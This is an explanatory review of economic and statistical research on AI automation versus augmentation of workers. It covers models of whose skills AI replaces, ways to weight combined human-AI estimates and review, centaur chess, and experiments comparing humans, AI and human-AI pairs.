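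Brynjolfsson illustrates the limits of automation by imagining an ancient Greece in which machines do every existing job. The Greeks have unlimited pottery, tunics and carts, and no work to do, but they still treat disease with incense and chanting. Most of the value economies have created since ancient Greece came from new goods and services.

He also cites the more than tenfold growth in median wages since 1820 as evidence that augmentation has mattered more than automation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the machines behind the growth augmented some workers and replaced others. He gives the example of a bulldozer making its driver much more valuable, but bulldozers also replace workers who dig with shovels.

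### When automation helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) centred their reply to Brynjolfsson, *The Turing Transformation*, on this overlap. They argued that automating one person's task can augment another person, so the key question is whose skill the machine replaces.

In their model, making a product requires two tasks in equal amounts. The first needs a rare skill, and anyone can do the second. The following figures are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. A skilled worker who does both tasks produces $100 of goods a day. Anyone can earn $60 a day elsewhere, and there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one. Firms hire only skilled workers because the others are too slow at the first task, and splitting the tasks between two people wastes too much effort.

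Now an AI system automates the first task. Every worker, skilled or not, can spend the whole day on the second task and produce $120 of goods. The AI costs a quarter of that, and if firms compete for workers, each worker earns the remaining $90. Each unskilled worker gains $30, while a skilled worker who used to earn the full $100 loses $10. The three workers together earned at most $220 before and earn $270 now.

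If everyone has the rare skill, as in an earlier model by Acemoglu, no group of workers gains. The AI leaves $90 instead of $100, so a firm would not benefit overall from adopting it, but the threat of adoption still weakens the workers' bargaining position. Agrawal and colleagues identify this case with the Turing Trap.

London taxi drivers are an example of the first version. Most studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and then digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but many other people could now drive for a living. Translation software similarly threatens translators, but one study found that it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues also point to technologies such as the computer and the internet, which looked like augmentation because they did things people could not do, but which mainly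 helped educated workers and widened inequality.

The unskilled workers' gain depends on two assumptions. The first is that the product's price stays constant while output more than triples, from $100 to $360 for every skilled worker. If the extra supply cut the price by a third, the $90 would fall to $60 and the unskilled workers would gain nothing. The second is that workers rather than the AI's owners receive the $90. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that owners with enough market power could take the gains. This is close to Brynjolfsson's worry, since a worker whose only remaining task is one that anybody can do has little bargaining power. Agrawal and colleagues make a good case against classifying technologies as either automating or augmenting, but they do not resolve the problem of who has the power to claim the gains.

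### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) replaced the two categories with five in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise commands a high price only when someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in three days or less, while a controller needs years of training.

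| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model of the electric stripper | Up or down, depending on prices |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for existing experts |
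| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks require new skills to plan and install | Up |

The two augmenting categories are ambiguous because, as in the socket example, the price may fall faster than output rises. With the robot, even if cheap installation causes a boom in demand, the extra work goes to robots. Only the creation of new tasks increases the demand for expertise without increasing the supply of people competing to provide it, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues say it is the only category that is unambiguously pro-worker.

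Expertise-levelling is the hardest category to fit into the co-pilot model. Before the pulse oximeter, measuring blood oxygen required someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The device let a medical technician do it alone, which made that technician more useful but the other workers' skills less scarce.

An AI assistant that helps novices most has the same effect. Suppose an insurer pays examiners with ten years' experience twice as much as new ones because they make better decisions on difficult claims. If a co-pilot brings the new examiners up to the same standard, the insurer has less reason to pay extra for experience. The experienced examiners are as good as before, and may even be a little faster, but many more people can now do what they do. They keep their advantage only if they move on to work that assisted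 novices cannot do.

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second, which most AI co-pilots resemble, helps qualified mechanics diagnose rare faults but also lets junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

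New work does not always require much expertise or pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery, which people can learn quickly, so they paid little. New work also does not necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mainly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education.

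An AI tool's effect on workers also depends on the employer's aims, not just the tool's design. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides custodial workers with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in whether the employer wants to support workers' autonomy or reduce it.

### Is there a market failure?

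Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why firms might not buy pro-worker AI even if it is very productive. One is that skilled workers often earn more than they could elsewhere, because the firm depends on them. Owners can therefore gain from a technology that makes these workers easier to replace, even if it leaves less money to share. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product brings in $100, of which the workers get $50 and the owners $50. The workers could earn only $30 elsewhere. A machine makes them easy to replace but lowers the total to $90. If the firm can now pay the workers $30, the owners get $60.

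Developers' incentives may also be skewed toward automation. Companies that already sell automation software have the staff and customers to sell more of it, and many AI researchers see the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence, a machine that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence that they have distorted AI development. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotes. The abstract of the Brookings edition says that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while the working-paper version says only that they "may lead to underinvestment".

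They also consider that firms may not be investing in pro-worker tools because they expect general AI to make the tools obsolete before the investment pays off. In February 2026, they doubted that such AI was close. If the firms are right about the timing, each firm's decision not to invest could be sound, even if the result is bad for workers.

Patents might provide better evidence, because they record what inventors are trying to build. Constantinides and Quercia (2025) concluded in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* that automation dominates AI patents. They based this on two studies they had done with colleagues, but neither supports such a strong conclusion.

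Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, compared the text of 24,758 US patents from 2015 to 2022 with 17,879 descriptions of work tasks. They found the closest patent for each task and counted the task as affected by AI if the match was close enough. But a patent and a task can use similar words whether the invention replaces the worker or helps her. One match paired the work of MRI technologists with a neural network that detects when a patient moves, which could replace the technologists or help them. Another paired machine operators' task of changing their machines' programs with a system for registering network changes on a blockchain, which probably wouldn't replace or help the operators.

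When Septiandri and colleagues measured augmentation separately, they found that AI was likely to augment rather than replace some occupations, including hearing aid specialists and electronics repairers. The study relies on old patents, however, and it ranked insurance underwriters and proofreaders among the twenty occupations least affected by AI, which would be hard to defend now that language models read and write.

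The smaller study, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), used 3,237 patents, effectively from 2015 to 2019. It sorted tasks by whether they were mental or physical, predictable or unpredictable, and solitary or collaborative, and found that AI patents mostly matched solitary tasks. Constantinides and Quercia treat this as a sign of replacement, but a person can work alone with a tool that augments her, as Engelbart's architect did. Kim and colleagues also selected their patents using keywords that included "planning" and "robot". *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that selecting patents by keyword can miss relevant inventions and include irrelevant ones.

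Both studies found more AI patents relating to industries with more unfilled jobs. This correlation covers only a few industries, but it is consistent with inventors automating work for which employers cannot find people. Even if an accurate count showed that 80 per cent of patents were aimed at automation, it would not establish a market failure, because nobody knows what the best percentage would be. Constantinides and Quercia suggest that automation is common partly because augmenting people is difficult. If so, distorted incentives do not explain all of the imbalance.

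### The automation-augmentation paradox

The theories so far mostly cover how a technology affects workers when a firm adopts it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) examined what happens afterwards and argued that automation and augmentation lead to each other, so a firm cannot simply choose augmentation and keep it.

Symrise, a fragrance company, began with augmentation. For two years its master perfumers worked with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. Once the system was reliable enough, Symrise let it generate ideas for new formulas by itself. This automated one task but augmented the tasks around it. The perfumers now enter the customer's requirements, choose among the system's formulas, and sometimes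 go through hundreds of rounds with it to refine their choice. The bank JP Morgan Chase took a similar path in hiring. Its managers spent a year helping a system find good predictors of job performance, and the bank then automated the assessment of candidates.

Problems arise when conditions change. If the bank starts to need data scientists, predictors based on its existing employees may work less well, and people have to help retrain the system. But by then the bank may have dismissed the managers who knew how to assess candidates, or those managers may have lost the skill through disuse. Raisch and Krakowski describe this as a vicious cycle. A firm automates to save money, its competitors do the same to keep up, and over time they all lose the human skills they would need to change their processes. Each decision to automate may be sensible by itself and still erode some of the skill that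 later augmentation requires.

They also see a risk in relying on augmentation, which takes time and expert labour, often fails, and preserves human biases. A firm that has already spent heavily on it may keep spending to justify the original decision. They recommend moving between automation and augmentation while keeping people responsible for the whole process.

Their argument draws on earlier research and company examples, so it explains how the cycle could work but doesn't show how often it happens. Part of it is also out of date, because they expected people to remain necessary partly because each machine could do only the task it had been trained for, and general-purpose models now handle many kinds of work. If an AI system can detect that the bank's needs have changed and revise its own predictors, the bank loses less by letting its managers' skills fade.

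If the system cannot do this, making someone responsible for the result will not replace the missing skill. Symrise's master perfumers could correct the machine because they had spent years composing fragrances themselves. A perfumer who joins after the change may spend her career choosing among formulas the system has composed. She would be responsible for the result, but she might not know what to do if none of the formulas were any good.

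## Statistical models: when a human and an AI together beat either alone

A person responsible for a machine's output, like the perfumer at Symrise, may not be able to improve it. Whether they can depends on things an employer can measure, including how large the person's errors are and how often they coincide with the machine's. The calculation is different when the human and the AI each make an estimate and someone combines them than when the human reviews the AI's answer, as in the co-pilot model.

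### The best weight for a human estimate

Suppose a claims examiner and an AI system each estimate the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen. Over many claims, the errors of each average out to zero. The typical size of her errors (their standard deviation) is s_H, and the typical size of the AI's is s_A. The correlation between their errors, r, is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the insurer gives weight w to her estimate and 1 − w to the AI's, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is

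V = w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_A

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the variance as small as possible:

w = (s_A² − r·s_H·s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2r·s_H·s_A)

Statisticians have combined forecasts in this way since the 1960s. In the table below, the examiner's errors are typically $2,000 and the AI's $1,000, so s_H is 2 and s_A is 1, in thousands of dollars. Working alone, the examiner has a variance of 4 and the AI a variance of 1.

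| Error correlation r | Best weight on the examiner | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

When the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the examiner's estimate is one fifth. If she estimates $15,000 and the AI estimates $10,000, the best combined estimate is $11,000. With this weighting, the pair does better than the AI alone, even though her errors are twice as large. If the insurer instead weights the two estimates equally, the variance is 1.25, compared with 1 for the AI alone, so it would do better to ignore her estimate. The pair does worse than the AI alone whenever her estimate gets a weight above 0.4.

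When the correlation between the examiner's errors and the AI's is 0.5, her estimate should get no weight. Suppose the AI averages the prices of 16 similar repairs, the examiner averages 4, and each price is an equally rough guide. If the AI has not seen her 4 repairs, the best estimate is the average of all 20, which gives her a weight of 4/20, or 0.2. If her 4 are among the AI's 16, the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.5, and the AI's estimate already includes all her information.

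The weight in the last row is negative because, at a correlation of 0.8, an estimate from her that is higher than the AI's is a sign that both are too high, so the best combined figure is below the AI's. Her estimate is still informative, but only about the AI's error, and few insurers would use it that way.

An examiner's independence can therefore matter more than her general competence. Suppose the insurer could replace her with an expert whose errors are typically only $1,250 but have a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's. The expert's estimate should get no weight, whereas including the estimate of the less accurate examiner, whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, reduces the variance by 20 per cent. In general, a person's estimate should get positive weight only if r is less than s_A/s_H. This limit falls if the AI becomes more accurate and the person does not.

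The insurer has to estimate these quantities from past claims. Forecasters have often found that a simple average works better than supposedly optimal weights, because small samples give poor estimates of the weights. Averaging helps when the forecasts are about equally accurate, but not when one has four times the variance of the other. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies how to combine predictions without knowing exactly how good the information behind them is. It shows that if the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can choose a strategy that guarantees an improvement. The formula partly explains this, because with a negative correlation the best weight on the human is above zero however inaccurate she is.

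### When the answer is a category

Many decisions are between categories, such as whether a burst pipe or a slow leak caused the damage, so there are no numbers to average. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan et al., 2021) uses the AI's stated probabilities together with a record of how often, for each correct answer, the person gives each possible answer.

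Suppose the AI gives a 60 per cent probability to a burst pipe and 40 per cent to a leak, and the examiner says it was a leak. In the past, she has said "leak" for 80 per cent of real leaks and 10 per cent of burst pipes. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a leak and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a burst pipe. Dividing 0.32 by the sum of the two, 0.38, gives an 84 per cent probability of a leak. Kerrigan and colleagues found that in image classification, this method could improve on a person's accuracy even when the model was less accurate than the person.

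*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that the method assumes the person's answers are independent of the model's. If the examiner and the AI both relied on the same mistaken report from a plumber, a confidence of 84 per cent would be far too high.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a rule in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The rule needs no weights or records. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and all errors are independent, the rule is right 91 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be right 90 per cent of the time and take more labour, since the rule needs a second person in only 29 per cent of cases. In this example, the AI does better alone once its accuracy passes about 94 per cent.

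The result also depends on whose errors are correlated. In the paper's simulations, the rule beat both the AI and the majority vote over a wider range of accuracies when people tended to make the same mistakes as each other but not as the machine. It never beat both when people tended to make the same mistakes as the machine but not as each other, a case the paper describes as highly unlikely.

### When review helps

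To model review, let e be the share of answers the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of right answers that she spoils by changing them. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which requires e·d to be greater than (1 − e)·f. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts if she catches half of the errors and spoils 2 per cent of the right answers.

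| AI error rate | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Right drafts spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 19.6 | 2.96% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but with the better system she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change by mistake, so her review raises the error rate by almost half. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when the AI's own error rate is f/(d + f), or about 3.8 per cent.

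A real reviewer's d and f will probably change as the system improves. If rare errors make her less attentive and she catches only a quarter of them, the break-even point rises to 7.4 per cent.

Even with an accurate system, review can help if the insurer can tell which drafts are likely to be wrong. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are in 100 drafts that the system marks as uncertain. If the examiner reviews only those, she corrects 6 errors and spoils about 2 right answers, so the overall error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Reviewing everything would raise it to nearly 3 per cent.

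Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. At the 2 per cent error rate, the examiner corrects 10 drafts and introduces errors into 19.6. Suppose each error she corrects is a wrongful refusal that would have cost the insurer $5,000 in legal disputes, and each one she introduces is a $500 overpayment. Her review then saves $50,000 and loses $9,800, so it is worth doing even though it makes the decisions less accurate on average.

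Review can also do harm even when it improves accuracy, if the errors it introduces cost more than the ones it corrects. At the 10 per cent error rate, suppose the 50 errors she corrects are overpayments of $200 each and the 18 she introduces are wrongful refusals costing $2,000 each. Her review then saves $10,000 but causes $36,000 in losses. The insurer also pays for about 83 hours of her time, at five minutes a draft. It may have other reasons to keep her, such as legal accountability, but it cannot assume that her review reduces harm.

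### Correlation neglect

A reviewer also has to decide how much to trust the AI when it disagrees with her, and how much more confident to be when it agrees. People often treat two opinions as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. In the kitchen example, suppose the AI's 16 repairs include the examiner's 4, but she thinks hers are new. She gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2, which would have reduced the variance to 0.8 if they were new. Instead, the variance rises to 1.12, and the pair does worse than the AI alone because she has counted her 4 repairs twice.

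*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which it matters a great deal whether the human's and the AI's errors are independent. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same scan, the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who overlooked this correlation might treat a patient who was very probably healthy.

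The framework treats the effect of AI assistance as the value of the new information it gives the human, minus a penalty for using that information badly. Assistance makes the human perform worse when the penalty exceeds the value. This helps explain why experiments with human-AI pairs have had mixed results. It also helps explain why an AI that scores better on a benchmark may not be a better assistant, since it may have improved at things its user already knew.

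### The automation threshold

To measure overlap, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of independent pieces of evidence. The human has some of them and the AI has others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. They measure accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so that each new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. The precision of what everyone knows beforehand is τ_0, that of the human's evidence is τ_H, and that of the AI's is τ_A. A human who neglects the overlap has an expected squared error of

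1/T + 2λ·τ_A/T²

where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. The first term is the error she would have if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. The AI alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). It becomes better than the assisted human once its precision passes the automation threshold:

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ

The table shows which arrangement is best when τ_0 and τ_H are both 1.

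| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | AI precision below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 0.6 | AI precision below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 0.85 | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when little of its evidence is already familiar to the human. When more than half is familiar, a weak AI makes her perform worse, because she mistakes repetition for confirmation. When the overlap in evidence is very high, the pair is never the best choice, and the employer should switch directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

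Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. To prove this, they assume that all errors follow a bell curve and that the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. They also assume that the human knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are, but never learns that their evidence overlaps. Finally, they assume that this overlap is greater than zero and stays fixed, while the AI's precision can rise past the threshold.

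The last assumption conflicts with their own account of where precision comes from, because the available evidence limits how precise an AI can be. Suppose an insurance file contains 20 useful facts, each adding 0.1 to precision. The examiner knows 5 of them and has learned 5 facts that aren't in the file by phoning the claimant, so her precision is 1 and the overlap is 5/20, or 0.25. Even an AI that uses the whole file perfectly has a precision of 2, below the threshold of 2.56. The expected squared error is 0.31 for the pair and 0.33 for the AI alone, so the examiner is still useful despite her correlation neglect.

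Now suppose the insurer gives the AI transcripts of her calls. The AI then has 25 facts, including all 10 of hers, so the overlap rises to 0.4, the AI's precision rises to 2.5 and the threshold falls to 1.71. Access to her calls has moved the AI past the threshold, and its expected squared error alone is now 0.29, compared with 0.32 for the pair. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant while new models draw on the same sources, but they accept that it can change when AI gets new sources.

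The threshold also depends on the mistake the examiner makes in using the AI's signal. If she used it as well as possible, the model would never favour automation, since she could always leave the AI's answer alone when she had nothing to add. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise overlap, designing interfaces that separate new information from old, and training AI to predict what people miss. But the model counts only errors and leaves out the examiner's salary. Even if her perfect use of the AI improved decisions by a tenth of a per cent, the insurer might decide that this did not justify her salary.

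### Human-computer chess teams

Chess provides a long record of how the human contribution changed as machines improved. Garry Kasparov (2010), the former world champion, described how it began in *The New York Review of Books*. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. The machines caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation.

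In 2005, a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Human-computer teams, or centaurs, beat even the strongest machines playing alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two amateurs using three computers, whose skill at directing the machines outweighed the chess knowledge of their grandmaster opponents. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, note that the series ran to eight tournaments, ending in 2008, and that centaurs continued to do well in it although programs were already stronger than any human.

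The centaurs' lead is less clear when measured by the quality of their moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances in these tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later program to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves the program rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

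The humans contributed mostly skills other than playing chess, such as knowing when to trust which machine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine chess, where engine chess means that programs play by themselves after people select and adjust them. The ability to work well with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary playing strength.

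Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated that skill. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table shows the scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Player or team | Average score per game |
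|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess program | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained to choose between the two | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The trained network did better than the chess expert even though it never saw the moves the two players proposed. Making the expert stronger helped little, perhaps because the expert judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. When the researchers replaced Leela with much stronger versions, neither the expert nor the trained network could make the team better than Leela alone. The oracle still could, so the human-like player had a few useful moves to offer, but neither realistic manager could find them.

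The same thing happened in competitive chess, where a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament in 2017 and the best centaur came third. Under the weight formula, the human's contribution can shrink quickly as the machine improves. If the human's typical error stays at 2 and the machine's falls from 1 to 0.2, the human's best weight falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, even with independent errors. Adding a second machine as accurate as the first would reduce the error variance by 25 per cent, even if the two machines' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

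Programs now combine machines in this way without a human. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that the human's main job in a centaur was often to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice. It describes a newer system that combines up to ten AI players, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system played better than AlphaZero alone.

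Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and use any engine, shows how little a person can now add. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and fourteen draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who appears to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted only one ordinary decisive result in the other 120 games. Games are drawn partly because both sides play almost without error, so a small human contribution might not show in the results.

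The champion himself thinks the change was recent. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 event with a prepared move that engines of the time undervalued unless they searched deeply. Since then, engines based on neural networks have removed most such opportunities. He thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for dozens of moves in positions with locked pawns, exploiting small advantages that engines may not recognise. He tried this in the championship and drew.

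Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to face similar pressure within a decade. Chess is a harsh test of human-AI teams, however, because both players and their machines can see the whole board, so the human in a centaur team could offer only better judgement about facts the computer already had. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where each player has hidden cards.

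## Experiments on speed and accuracy: human, AI and the two together

In most jobs, the person and the machine do not see all the same facts, so a person could still improve on a system that is more accurate than they are. To find out whether people do, researchers need to measure performance under three conditions, called the arms of a study: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

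### Why a study needs three arms

In the earlier example of complementarity, an AI system raised a claims examiner's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, but the system alone was right 90 per cent of the time. A study with only two arms, examiners with the system and examiners without it, would show the improvement but not that the system did better alone. The study would have given the same result if the system alone had been right only 75 per cent of the time, although the pair would then have been more accurate than either alone.

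Few studies of people working with AI also test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 451 experiments in which people worked with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Only 54 (12 per cent) included this test.

That count covers laboratory experiments as well as workplaces, and workplace studies have extra reasons to leave out the AI-only arm. A clinic that let software treat patients alone would risk their health, and a language model cannot examine patients by touch. A call centre would have to let its software answer real customers to measure how many problems it solves per hour. Companies also usually want to know whether a tool helps their staff, which they can learn by comparing staff with and without it. The same comparison is enough where the law requires a human to decide, because the employer can then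 choose only whether to provide the tool.

### What the pooled experiments show

The best-known meta-analysis on this subject, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

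| Experiments | Human with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All | Human alone | +0.64 |
| All | Better of human and AI alone | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | Better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | Better of the two alone | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI at the start | Better of the two alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human at the start | Better of the two alone | −0.54 |

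On average, AI made people better at the task, but the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average therefore mostly measures the co-pilot arrangement as researchers had built and tested it by mid-2023.

The gain for creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. But the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can fill in, such as the boilerplate in a document, while in most of the decision experiments the human and the AI each made the whole decision.

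Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface and participant pool, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so the two together did better than either did alone.

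Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another possible reason, based on the weighting formula, is that a much less accurate partner should get little weight, so even moderate influence from that partner makes the combined result worse. If either explanation is right, the co-pilot arrangement should lose its advantage on more tasks as AI improves, unless people get better at using AI.

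The method slightly exaggerates the loss. It compares the two together with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in each experiment, and when they are about equally good, chance decides which one that is. An employer choosing in advance would sometimes pick the wrong one. This matters little when one is far better than the other.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, but the pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the second effect to −0.20. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the results do not show that human-AI pairs have become worse.

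In the 2024 analysis, people did no better when the AI explained its answers. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were correlated with larger gains over the human alone, but the experiments differed in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which is too few to rule out a modest rate of error.

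### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The pooled averages do not show why pairs fall short. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the value of human context from people's ability to combine it with a machine's advice. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists each read chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray only, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added, and with both.

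The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can settle what an ambiguous image shows. A cloudy area on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without a cough. The AI, CheXpert, received only the X-ray, so the history was the kind of information that humans are supposed to contribute in the co-pilot model.

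Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average assessment of five experienced chest radiologists on each case. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. Giving participants the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. Giving them the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, although they moved their own estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer.

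The gains and losses from AI help cancelled out on average. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. These losses mean that they used the predictions imperfectly, because seeing a prediction would never make a person who used it perfectly do worse.

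Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image, a form of the correlation neglect described earlier. The radiologists did have something to add, since statistically combining their readings with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the participants. The context condition held, but the joint result still failed because the radiologists combined the information badly. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

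The measured benefit of seeing the patient history is small, and it may be overstated because the five experts who set the standard had seen the history too, which made radiologists who saw it more likely to agree with them. However, Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards. The AI is also old, published in 2019. Privacy law and the cost of removing personal details made patient histories hard to use for training. A hospital whose current system can read the notes would have to repeat the experiment to find out what useful information its radiologists still have that the system lacks.

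### Early trials with language models

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the first large workplace study of a language model, covered 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. In 2020 and 2021, the company introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model from OpenAI, that suggested replies during text chats. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually and not at random, the researchers compared workers who already had it with others who were still waiting. They did not test the AI working alone.

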